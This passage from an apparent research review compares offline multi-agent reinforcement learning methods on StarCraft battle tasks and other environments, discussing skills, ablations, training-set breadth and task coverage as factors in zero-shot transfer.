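| Marine-Easy, medium | 73 | 68 | 75 | 71 | 77 | 78 |
| Marine-Easy, medium-expert | 70 | 64 | 78 | 48 | 64 | 73 |
| Marine-Easy, medium-replay | 41 | 6 | 72 | 11 | 4 | 77 |
| Marine-Hard, expert | 55 | 14 | 59 | 47 | 48 | 62 |
| Marine-Hard, medium | 39 | 28 | 44 | 26 | 35 | 47 |
| Marine-Hard, medium-expert | 49 | 17 | 55 | 39 | 44 | 56 |
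| Marine-Hard, medium-replay | 47 | 39 | 48 | 41 | 42 | 48 |
| Stalker-Zealot, expert | 62 | 50 | 73 | 61 | 63 | 69 |
| Stalker-Zealot, medium | 21 | 10 | 22 | 20 | 25 | 17 |
| Stalker-Zealot, medium-expert | 31 | 26 | 62 | 37 | 38 | 40 |
| Stalker-Zealot, medium-replay | 12 | 8 | 25 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

ODIS does better than imitation in ten of the twelve rows in the HiSSD paper, but worse in all twelve in the SD-CQL paper. The imitation results also differ between the papers, by 20 points on Marine-Easy with expert recordings. Differences in how researchers train and score the same method can therefore change its results by more than the apparent benefit of skills.

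The scoring also favours HiSSD, because Liu and colleagues report their best policies while Wang and colleagues report their final ones. Results from the best policies may not be strictly zero-shot. With expert recordings, HiSSD's average lead over imitation shrinks from about 15 points to about 5 if BC-t's scores from the SD-CQL paper replace the weaker imitation scores.

SD-CQL beats BC-t in eleven of the twelve rows. Averaged over the three sets, its lead is 4 points with expert recordings, 3 with medium ones, and about 15 with medium-expert and medium-replay ones. The last two types mix good and bad play. BC-t copies both, while value learning can favour the actions that led to more reward. Much of SD-CQL's advantage may therefore come from better offline learning, whether or not it uses skills.

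On the stalker and zealot tasks, HiSSD does worse than imitation when trained on medium recordings. Liu and colleagues suspect that general patterns are harder to learn from limited data when a team has several unit types.

### What happens when researchers remove the skills

Wang and colleagues trained versions of SD-CQL with parts removed, using expert recordings of a single battle. The table gives the win rate on the training battle and the average win rate on four held-out battles, which were larger than 3m or smaller than 10m.

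| Version | 3m, training | Larger battles | 10m, training | Smaller battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SD-CQL | 100 | 51 | 99 | 74 |
| No skills | 99 | 30 | 100 | 34 |
| No imitation | 98 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 100 | 46 | 1 | 15 |

Removing only the skills barely changes the training win rates but lowers the held-out averages by 21 and 41 points. This is the best evidence in these papers that learning skills helps with transfer itself. If skills only made offline learning more effective, removing them should also have lowered the training win rates, although scores so close to 100 per cent could hide a small effect.

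The last row complicates this because, after training on 3m, a version with neither skills nor imitation did nearly as well as the full method. Adding skills to that version made no clear difference. Skills helped only when the policy also imitated recorded actions. Perhaps imitation makes the policy depend on details of the training battle, and the skill vector reduces that dependence. The results on 10m don't resolve this, because policies without imitation failed to learn even the training battle.

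Removing skills from SD-CQL also removes next-observation prediction, so the benefit of skills may come from learning how battles unfold rather than from anything a player would recognise as a tactic.

HiSSD's tests on Marine-Hard use all four kinds of recordings. The averages given here are the paper's own and differ slightly from those calculated from individual battles.

| Recordings | Training, full HiSSD | Training, no common skills | Held-out, full HiSSD | Held-out, no common skills |
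|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 84.5 | 80.7 | 61.2 | 45.8 |
| Medium | 55.9 | 52.7 | 48.6 | 38.4 |
| Medium-expert | 64.2 | 56.0 | 57.6 | 47.2 |
| Medium-replay | 51.9 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The common skills again matter more on held-out battles. With expert recordings, removing them lowers performance by 15 points on held-out battles and 4 on training battles, and leaves HiSSD no better than imitation. But this also removes the part of the method that uses the value network, so the drop might come from weaker value learning.

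Other tests in the paper make that less likely, at least for expert recordings. Liu and colleagues varied how optimistic the value network was and how strongly its estimates weighted the training examples, and in every setting the average win rate on held-out tasks stayed between about 59 and 62 per cent.

The evidence for task-specific skills is weaker. The paper gives identical win rates in every case for HiSSD without these skills and HiSSD without state prediction, so one set of results is probably mislabelled. Multiplying the weight on telling tasks apart by a thousand also made little difference. But when Liu and colleagues replaced the comparison between battles with a loss that doesn't use examples from other battles, the held-out win rate with expert recordings fell from 61 to 53 per cent.

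Other improvements can help as much as explicit skills. *STAIRS-Former* has no separate skill component, but its attention and memory design gave it a higher average held-out win rate than HiSSD. HyGen learns common skills like those of ODIS, but also benefits from adding live play to the recordings. In Liu and colleagues' comparison using medium recordings, it won 91 per cent of games on the unseen 4m task, compared with 77 per cent for HiSSD.

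### Individual skills and team tactics

All these methods assume that battles can be broken down into skills, but they differ in whether a skill belongs to one agent or to a team. SD-CQL derives each skill from a single agent's observation, which Wang and colleagues say makes it easier to handle teams of different sizes. Others argue that describing a team one agent at a time misses how the agents coordinate.

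Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, take this second view. Their method, BiKT, defines a tactic as a coordinated combination of individual skills. It works in three steps:

1. Learn a vector for each agent's skill from recorded play.
2. Compress the team's combination of skills into a tactic vector, and build a codebook, which is a limited list of such vectors.
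3. Train a transformer to infer skills and tactics in sequence and use both in choosing actions.

For example, one marine might retreat while four attack. Each marine's skill describes what that marine does, but the tactic also includes the fact that the others are covering the retreat. Zhang and colleagues report strong generalisation to unseen tasks in SMAC and in a simpler set of multi-agent games.

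*Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* learns skills for subgroups of agents. These skills could suit larger battles, where a team may split up to fight several smaller ones.

SD-CQL's high win rate on 5m after training on 10m alone shows that individual skills can contribute a lot to transfer. Its agents can still coordinate without a separate tactic vector because they learn from a shared reward and training combines their values into a team value.

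Battles also get smaller as units die. Liu and colleagues found that HiSSD's task-specific skills for different battles became more alike as this happened. A game of 10m can pass through moments with five marines on each side, but a game of 3m can't. This may be one reason SD-CQL transfers better from large battles to small ones than the other way round. But having such moments in the training data isn't enough, since BC-t was trained on the same 10m recordings and still lost almost every game on 5m.

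### From three marines to twelve

Wang and colleagues looked for shared skills directly. They trained SD-CQL on 3m, then recorded one game on 3m and one on 12m. They projected the skill vectors onto a two-dimensional plot and compared them with the replays. In both battles, marines with low health retreated and healthier ones attacked. On 12m, the attack skill included both firing and advancing, so the agents were not just repeating one fixed action.

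These observations fit the shared-tactics view, but the policy won only 31 per cent of its games on 12m. The battle itself is easy, since BC-t won every game there after training on expert recordings of 3m, 5m and 10m. A policy can therefore have recognisable skills for a winnable battle and still lose most of its games.

One possible reason is that a larger team has to carry out the same tactic differently. A standard marine has 45 health and deals 6 damage per shot, so killing one takes eight shots. Three marines firing together need three volleys and waste one shot. If twelve marines all fire at the same enemy at full health, they waste four shots, so it would be better for eight to fire at one enemy and four at another.

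Agents can't learn this difference from recordings of 3m, because with three marines the rules "everyone fires at the same enemy" and "no more than eight fire at the same enemy" lead to identical play. Agents that learned focus fire perfectly from those recordings could still follow the wrong rule on 12m.

Overkill can't be the whole explanation. Eight marines can kill a healthy enemy in one volley without wasting a shot, yet SD-CQL won only 45 per cent of games on 8m. The right moment to retreat may also change with team size. Withdrawing one marine removes a third of the team's fire on 3m but only a twelfth on 12m, so a policy trained on 3m may keep wounded marines in the fight for too long.

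### From marines to zealots

The rule for choosing between the two skills, which is to attack while healthy and retreat when wounded, is wrong against zealots. Marines following it would stand and shoot as the zealots approached, and would retreat only after the zealots had started hitting them.

To kite the zealots, the marines would have to start retreating while still unhurt. A policy trained on marines has learned to shoot and to move away, but not when to switch between the two. Its training also never required it to recognize when a melee enemy is too close.

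None of the three offline task sets tests this kind of transfer, because each uses the same unit types in its training and held-out battles. A suitable test would train a policy on marine battles and run it on a battle where marines have to kite zealots, so the allied units stay familiar. Researchers could then add recordings of another battle that requires kiting to the training data and see whether the win rate rises.

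How close marine battles are to 3s_vs_5z also depends on how broadly researchers define a skill. The battles share skills as broad as "attack" and "retreat", but the marine recordings may contain no examples of a skill as narrow as "step back between shots while unhurt". Researchers who choose the definition after seeing the win rate can therefore explain either good or poor transfer.

### The circularity objection

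If successful transfer is the only evidence that battles share skills, then "battles with shared skills transfer well" is true by definition and cannot be used to predict transfer. For example, STAIRS-Former usually lost on 7m_vs_8m after training on 5m_vs_6m and 9m_vs_10m. A supporter of the shared-tactics view could explain the losses by saying that 7m_vs_8m must need a different skill, but could also have explained wins by saying that the three battles share their skills.

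Published explanations can come close to this. Zhang and colleagues attribute DLM's zero-shot results to task similarity without measuring that similarity separately. *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* says its skills transfer "across relevant tasks without retraining", which doesn't specify how to recognise a relevant task in advance. Plots of skill vectors don't solve the problem if researchers watch the games before naming the skills.

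The best reply is to identify the tactics without using the transferred policy's win rate. One way is to write simple scripts for focus fire, retreat and kiting, and run each script on every battle. Two battles would be close if the same scripts did well on both. The scripts' win rates would depend on the battles alone, so researchers could use them to predict how well a learned policy would transfer before testing it.

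An existing hand-written script that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy wins many games on both 2s3z and 3s5z, so focus fire is useful in both. But MaskMA usually lost on 2s3z after mastering 3s5z, so it either hadn't learned this tactic or didn't use it.

In another test, researchers could freeze ODIS's trained decoder, choose the best learned skill at each step, and measure how well the decoder reproduces a specialist's actions on the held-out battle. If it does much worse there than on the training battles, the specialist is probably using a skill that the decoder lacks. The policy would still be zero-shot as long as the specialist's games did not influence it.

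*Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* presents COMAD, a method that keeps a growing library of skills and uses a density-based estimator to identify which ones are reusable. A similar estimator could avoid circularity by using behaviour rather than win rates. However, COMAD continues to learn skills from new recordings, so a zero-shot study would have to use the estimator only to measure closeness.

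Both tests have limits. A battle may have several winning tactics, and a specialist demonstrates only the one it has learned. The decoder test also needs recordings from the new battle, which researchers may not have. A measure of shared tactics would probably predict failures better than successes, because a policy may fail to use a skill it has. If every way of winning a battle requires kiting, a policy that can't kite will lose, but a policy that can kite may still lose by retreating too late.

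## How the breadth of the training set affects transfer

How close a held-out battle is to the training tasks depends on the whole training set, so adding a similar task can bring it closer. Few studies test how much this helps. MaskMA trained on 11 maps and never on fewer, while Liu and colleagues and *STAIRS-Former* trained on three battles per set. Hidaoui and colleagues did vary the number of training tasks while keeping the held-out tasks fixed.

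### Four environments and three methods

They used SMAX and three environments without combat.

| Environment | What the agents do | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | What is new in the held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAX | Marines fight marines | 5 | 7 | Other team sizes, up to 13 against 15 |
| RWARE | Robots fetch shelves in a warehouse | 8 | 12 | 16 or 32 robots instead of 2 to 8 |
| Connector | Agents link pairs of points on a grid without blocking each other | 10 | 11 | Larger grids, with 18 to 45 agents instead of 3 to 13 |
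| LBF | Agents collect food, sometimes only by working together | 5 | 4 | Other grids, with up to 8 agents instead of 2 to 5 |

The recordings came from Sable, a method that learns by playing. Hidaoui and colleagues trained it separately on each task and recorded games throughout training, so the data contain both poor and good play. They recorded about 50 million steps for each SMAX battle.

They then trained three kinds of policy on the recordings, all using Sable's network. BC-Sable copies the recorded actions. CQL-Sable estimates the value of each action and lowers its estimates for actions that the recordings don't support. Oryx also learns values but uses a different method to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

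The score for a held-out task is the policy's return divided by the best return Sable reached when trained on that task, so it compares the policy with a specialist. Hidaoui and colleagues trained each policy three times and tested the best saved version over 320 episodes. If they chose that version by its score on the held-out tasks, the test was not strictly zero-shot.

### Gains from training on more tasks

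The second column of the table gives the largest improvement over training on one task, averaged over the three methods. The other columns give held-out scores after training on every available task.

| Environment | Gain | Oryx | CQL-Sable | BC-Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAX | 3.2 times | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| RWARE | 5.4 times | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Connector | 2.9 times | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
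| LBF | 1.3 times | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Policies trained on all five SMAX battles score 0.83 on average, so a 3.2-fold gain implies that policies trained on one battle scored roughly 0.26. These scores are not win rates. SMAX gives one point for a win and can also reward damage and kills. Hidaoui and colleagues allowed for values of up to 2.5, so they probably used the extra rewards, and a team that narrowly lost could still score well.

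No method was best in every environment. On SMAX, the difference between CQL-Sable and BC-Sable is smaller than the standard error, so copying the recordings worked about as well as learning values. Hidaoui and colleagues suggest that results differ between environments because of the quality of the recordings. RWARE's recordings vary most in quality, which suits CQL-Sable, while those for LBF and Connector contain mostly expert play.

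As the number of training tasks in RWARE grew, scores on those tasks fell, but scores on held-out tasks kept rising. One policy used very different strategies in two warehouses of the same size. With two robots, as in training, it had them spread out to search. With 32, a number it had never trained with, robots that had finished moved to a corner to keep out of the way.

In every environment, held-out scores levelled off after a certain number of training tasks. Hidaoui and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network. In RWARE, increasing it from 116,000 to 6.2 million parameters improved both training and held-out scores. In SMAX, the benefit ended at much smaller network sizes.

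### More tasks or more data

Adding a task also adds recordings, so the five-battle SMAX policies had about 250 million recorded steps, while the one-battle policies had 50 million. Every run makes 60,000 updates with 480 sequences of 20 steps each, or 576 million steps in total, so training length doesn't explain the gain. A one-battle policy trains on each recorded step about 12 times, compared with about twice for a five-battle policy.

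To separate the effect of more data from that of more tasks, Hidaoui and colleagues fixed the training tasks and varied the number of recorded games. They did this only in RWARE, where the data for the full set of eight tasks grew from 48 million to 246 million steps. Scores on the training tasks improved, but held-out scores levelled off. Similarly, using only the better recordings from the last third of Sable's training run improved scores on the training tasks and barely changed held-out scores, although using only the first two thirds made both worse.

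This is good evidence that more recordings of the same warehouses are a poor substitute for new warehouses, but weaker evidence about StarCraft, because nobody ran the same test in SMAX. The SMAX tasks also use only marines, so the study can't show whether a broader training set helps with new unit types or mixes of units.

### What the ablations show

Hidaoui and colleagues also tested three parts of their training method in RWARE, using Oryx and CQL-Sable.

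| Change | Effect on held-out scores |
|---|---|
| Each update uses one randomly chosen task instead of a mixture | 37% lower |
| No masking or shuffling of agents | 16% lower |
| Ordinary value regression instead of classification into ranges | About 8% lower for Oryx, little change for CQL-Sable |

The first result shows that mixing tasks within each update helps. It doesn't show whether giving each task an equal share helps, because choosing one task at random for each update also gives every task an equal share in the long run. Mixing may help because updates from a single task partly undo what the policy learned from the others. A broad training set may therefore help much less if the policy learns from one task at a time.

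### Coverage of the SMAX tasks

When the training set includes all five battles (3m, 5m_vs_6m, 6m, 7m_vs_8m and 10m), 4m is 0.13 from the nearest training battle and 13m_vs_15m is 0.51 from it, measured in the scaled unit counts used for proxy coverage. The distance for 13m_vs_15m is √(0.30² + 0.417²), because it has three more allies and five more enemies than 10m, the nearest training battle.

The average distance for the seven held-out battles depends heavily on which battles are in the training set. We calculated it for every subset of the five training battles.

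| Number of training battles | Subset with the shortest average distance | Subset with the longest average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10m: 0.36 | 3m: 0.76 |
| 2 | 5m_vs_6m and 10m: 0.19 | 3m and 5m_vs_6m: 0.51 |
| 3 | 5m_vs_6m, 7m_vs_8m and 10m: 0.18 | 3m, 5m_vs_6m and 6m: 0.46 |
| 4 | All except 6m: 0.17 | All except 10m: 0.33 |
| 5 | All: 0.17 | All: 0.17 |

By this measure, 10m alone covers the held-out battles better than 3m, 5m_vs_6m and 6m together. Adding 6m to the other four doesn't change the average distance, because 6m isn't the nearest battle to any held-out one. The gain from multi-task training may also depend on the starting battle. Going from 3m to all five battles cuts the average distance by 0.59, but going from 10m to all five cuts it by only 0.19.

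### Do individual battles follow the distances?

If coverage predicts transfer, 13m_vs_15m should have the lowest score by a wide margin. Hidaoui and colleagues report only averages over the seven battles, so such a result could go unseen. CQL-Sable could have matched Sable on six battles, scored 0.23 on 13m_vs_15m, and still averaged 0.89.

*Hybrid Training for Enhanced Multi-task Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2024) gives separate results for a similar set of battles. Its method, HyGen, trains on the Marine-Hard battles 3m, 5m_vs_6m and 9m_vs_10m, using new play as well as recordings. The range of unit counts is the same as in the SMAX set, so the same scaling applies. The table gives HyGen's win rates with expert recordings.

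| Held-out battle | Distance | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5m | 0.08 | 99.5 |
| 10m | 0.10 | 93.5 |
| 4m | 0.13 | 95.8 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 0.13 | 25.7 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 0.13 | 57.2 |
| 10m_vs_12m | 0.19 | 13.8 |
| 7m_vs_8m | 0.26 | 28.9 |
| 12m | 0.34 | 85.2 |
| 13m_vs_15m | 0.58 | 9.5 |

HyGen did worst on the furthest battle, 13m_vs_15m, which may also be hard for any policy. The correlation between distance and win rate is −0.51, but it weakens to −0.24 without that battle. Win rates on the three battles at a distance of 0.13 range from 26 to 96 per cent. Coverage by unit count is therefore a rough guide to extreme cases, but it can't be used to rank the nearer battles.

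### The number of tasks and the choice of tasks

Each time Hidaoui and colleagues added a task, they changed both how many tasks the policy trained on and which ones. So an improvement could come from greater variety or from one added task that is close to the held-out tasks.

Wang and colleagues trained SD-CQL on expert recordings of 3m alone, 10m alone, and 3m, 5m and 10m together, which is a partial test of how breadth affects transfer. The table gives win rates in per cent.

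| Held-out battle | 3m only | 10m only | 3m, 5m and 10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4m | Not tested | 64 | 90 |
| 8m | 45 | 100 | 99 |
| 12m | 31 | Not tested | 93 |

Training on 3m, 5m and 10m together more than doubles the win rate on 8m compared with training on 3m alone, but training on 10m alone does just as well. On 4m, the three-battle policy does better than the policy trained on 10m alone, but the two extra battles, 3m and 5m, are the even fights closest in size to 4m. Neither result shows that the number of battles matters apart from which ones they are. The three-battle policy also had three times as many recorded games, which may have contributed to its higher win rates.

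A proper control would train a policy on all 31 possible subsets of the SMAX battles, with the same total number of recorded steps and updates each time. If the total were 50 million steps, a five-battle policy would get 10 million from each battle. Two comparisons would be especially useful:

- Training on 5m_vs_6m with 10m, or on 5m_vs_6m with 3m. Both sets have two battles, but their average distances are 0.19 and 0.51.
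- Training on all five battles, or on all except 6m. The distances are identical, so any difference would have to come from something other than coverage.

Researchers would also need to report each held-out battle separately. Testing one method with three runs per subset would take 93 training runs. Hidaoui and colleagues' runs took at most about 18 hours on one GPU, so the control would take at most about 1,700 GPU-hours.

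Even this control could not show that distance is the cause, since 10m also gives practice at smaller battles as marines die.

### New play on the same tasks

HyGen improves transfer without adding any tasks. It first learns a fixed set of skills from recordings, much as ODIS does. It then trains on a mixture of recordings and new games on the three training battles to learn when to use each skill. The share of recorded games in each training batch falls steadily from 100 to 10 per cent over 5,000 steps. (The printed formula makes the share rise, which must be a mistake because the text describes a fall.) During this stage, HyGen also keeps improving the network that turns skills into actions, so its skills can go beyond the recorded play.

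The held-out battles are still zero-shot because all the new games take place on training battles. The table compares the average win rates of HyGen and ODIS, which we calculated from the individual battles.

| Task set and recordings | ODIS, training | HyGen, training | ODIS, held-out | HyGen, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine-Hard, expert | 77.2 | 85.6 | 47.5 | 56.6 |
| Marine-Hard, medium | 62.2 | 67.4 | 34.5 | 52.7 |
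| Stalker-Zealot, expert | 82.0 | 90.7 | 62.8 | 76.0 |
| Stalker-Zealot, medium | 37.0 | 59.1 | 24.7 | 46.1 |

With medium-quality recordings of marine battles, HyGen leads by 5 points on the training battles and 18 points on the held-out ones. Both methods train on the same three battles, so the range of training battles can't explain the difference.

The variety of play within a task may matter even when the quantity doesn't. That could explain why this result seems to conflict with the RWARE one, where extra recordings of the same tasks barely helped. Those recordings came from the same Sable training runs as the rest, whereas HyGen generates its own games as it improves, so it can try actions that its medium-quality recordings lack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, gradually reducing the share of recordings worked better than fixing it at 20, 50 or 80 per cent.

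HyGen rarely won the battles in which its side was most outnumbered, even when it trained on newly played games as well as expert recordings. It won 14 per cent of games on 10m_vs_12m and 10 per cent on 13m_vs_15m.

### When tasks interfere with each other

The training error in the coverage theorem can rise as tasks are added. For example, in *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse*, an ordinary network trained jointly on expert recordings of all the marine battles won an average of 49 per cent of its games on those battles. OWL, which learns the battles in sequence and gives each one its own output layer, won 93 per cent. On a series of SMACv2 Zerg tasks in the same paper, joint training won 12 per cent and COMAD won 60 per cent.

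These results are on training tasks, and a method with separate output layers must also select one to use in a new battle. COMAD selects it using a few samples from that battle, so it isn't strictly zero-shot. After learning four other battles and then starting on 5m_vs_6m, it won nearly 30 per cent of games on 7m_vs_8m without training there. Its win rate rose above 40 per cent in the second stage of training on 5m_vs_6m, when COMAD draws on skills from earlier battles.

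Training on a nearby task can also improve play on a battle that the policy has already learned. When COMAD later trained on 7m_vs_8m, its win rate on 5m_vs_6m rose from about 60 to 80 per cent.

Communication is another way to help one policy play several tasks. In Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents learn a shared form of message for battles of different sizes. Their method, MCS, works in four steps:

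1. Each agent turns its observation into a message of fixed length.
2. The network scores how useful each message is to each teammate and drops those below a threshold.
3. The receiving agent combines the remaining messages and uses them to decide which units to pay attention to.
4. During training, a second network predicts the agents' actions from their messages, which encourages messages that help agents coordinate.

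Zhu and colleagues trained MCS, a method in which agents exchange messages, by live play on four marine battles together, and separately on three stalker–zealot battles. It did about as well as DT2GS, a multi-task method without communication, on the marine battles, and much better on the stalker–zealot ones. All the tests used training battles, so they don't show whether the messages help in a new battle. The agents also exchange messages during tests, so they aren't strictly decentralised.

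### Choosing which tasks to train on

Pantè and colleagues used a video-language model to choose the training tasks. In their method, VIP, a policy trains on one SMAC task for ten million steps. The model then receives a video of a game, the win rate and the list of earlier tasks, and recommends the next task. Each policy trains on a sequence of 16 tasks drawn from 12 maps, sometimes at different difficulty settings.

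They compared VIP with random task choices, with the same model without videos, and with two versions of PLR, which chooses tasks by a numerical estimate of how much the policy can still learn. They then trained each policy for another ten million steps on each of three held-out maps, so the results measure fine-tuning rather than zero-shot transfer. The table gives the final win rates in per cent.

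| Choice of training tasks | 10m_vs_11m | 3s_vs_4z | 3s5z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, trained from scratch | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| Random | 49 | 0 | 59 |
| Language model without video | 51 | 0 | 21 |
| PLR, two versions | 4 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| VIP | 53 | 84 | 76 |

Earlier training can make a policy worse at a new task. PLR selected its training tasks from a narrow range, and its policies ended up far worse on 10m_vs_11m than policies trained from scratch.

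Sharing a unit type with the held-out map also mattered less than one might expect. VIP did at least as well as random task selection on 10m_vs_11m, a marine map, although marines appeared in about 70 per cent of the randomly chosen tasks and only in the first task of each VIP sequence.

The two tasks nearest to 3s_vs_4z, 3s_vs_3z and 3s_vs_5z, appeared in almost all the training sequences, including random ones, but only the VIP policies learned to win on 3s_vs_4z. They were also the only policies to win any games on 3s_vs_5z after fine-tuning there. A nearby training task may therefore do little for transfer if the policy never learns to win it.
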